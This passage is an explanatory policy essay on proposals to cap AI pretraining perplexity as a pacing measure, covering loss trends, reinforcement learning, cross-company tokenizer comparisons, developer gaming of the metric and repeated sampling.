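Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's perplexity figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

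Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the delay to find better ways to train models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

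Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token is 0.70 when the other's is 0.91. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular problem.

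Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's worry about better training methods, and add that companies could adopt them all at once when a pause ended. They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and could become part of a broader agreement.

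A perplexity limit would do little about repeated sampling with existing models, since a user can make ten thousand attempts without changing the model's perplexity. The limit might do more about future models than Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning suggests. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, hundreds of attempts made up for missing reinforcement learning. If the same is true in hacking, pretraining loss could predict what a model can do in a thousand attempts better than what it can do in one. Nobody has published a test of this on dangerous tasks, and the gains from reinforcement learning in newer hacking models may be of a different kind.
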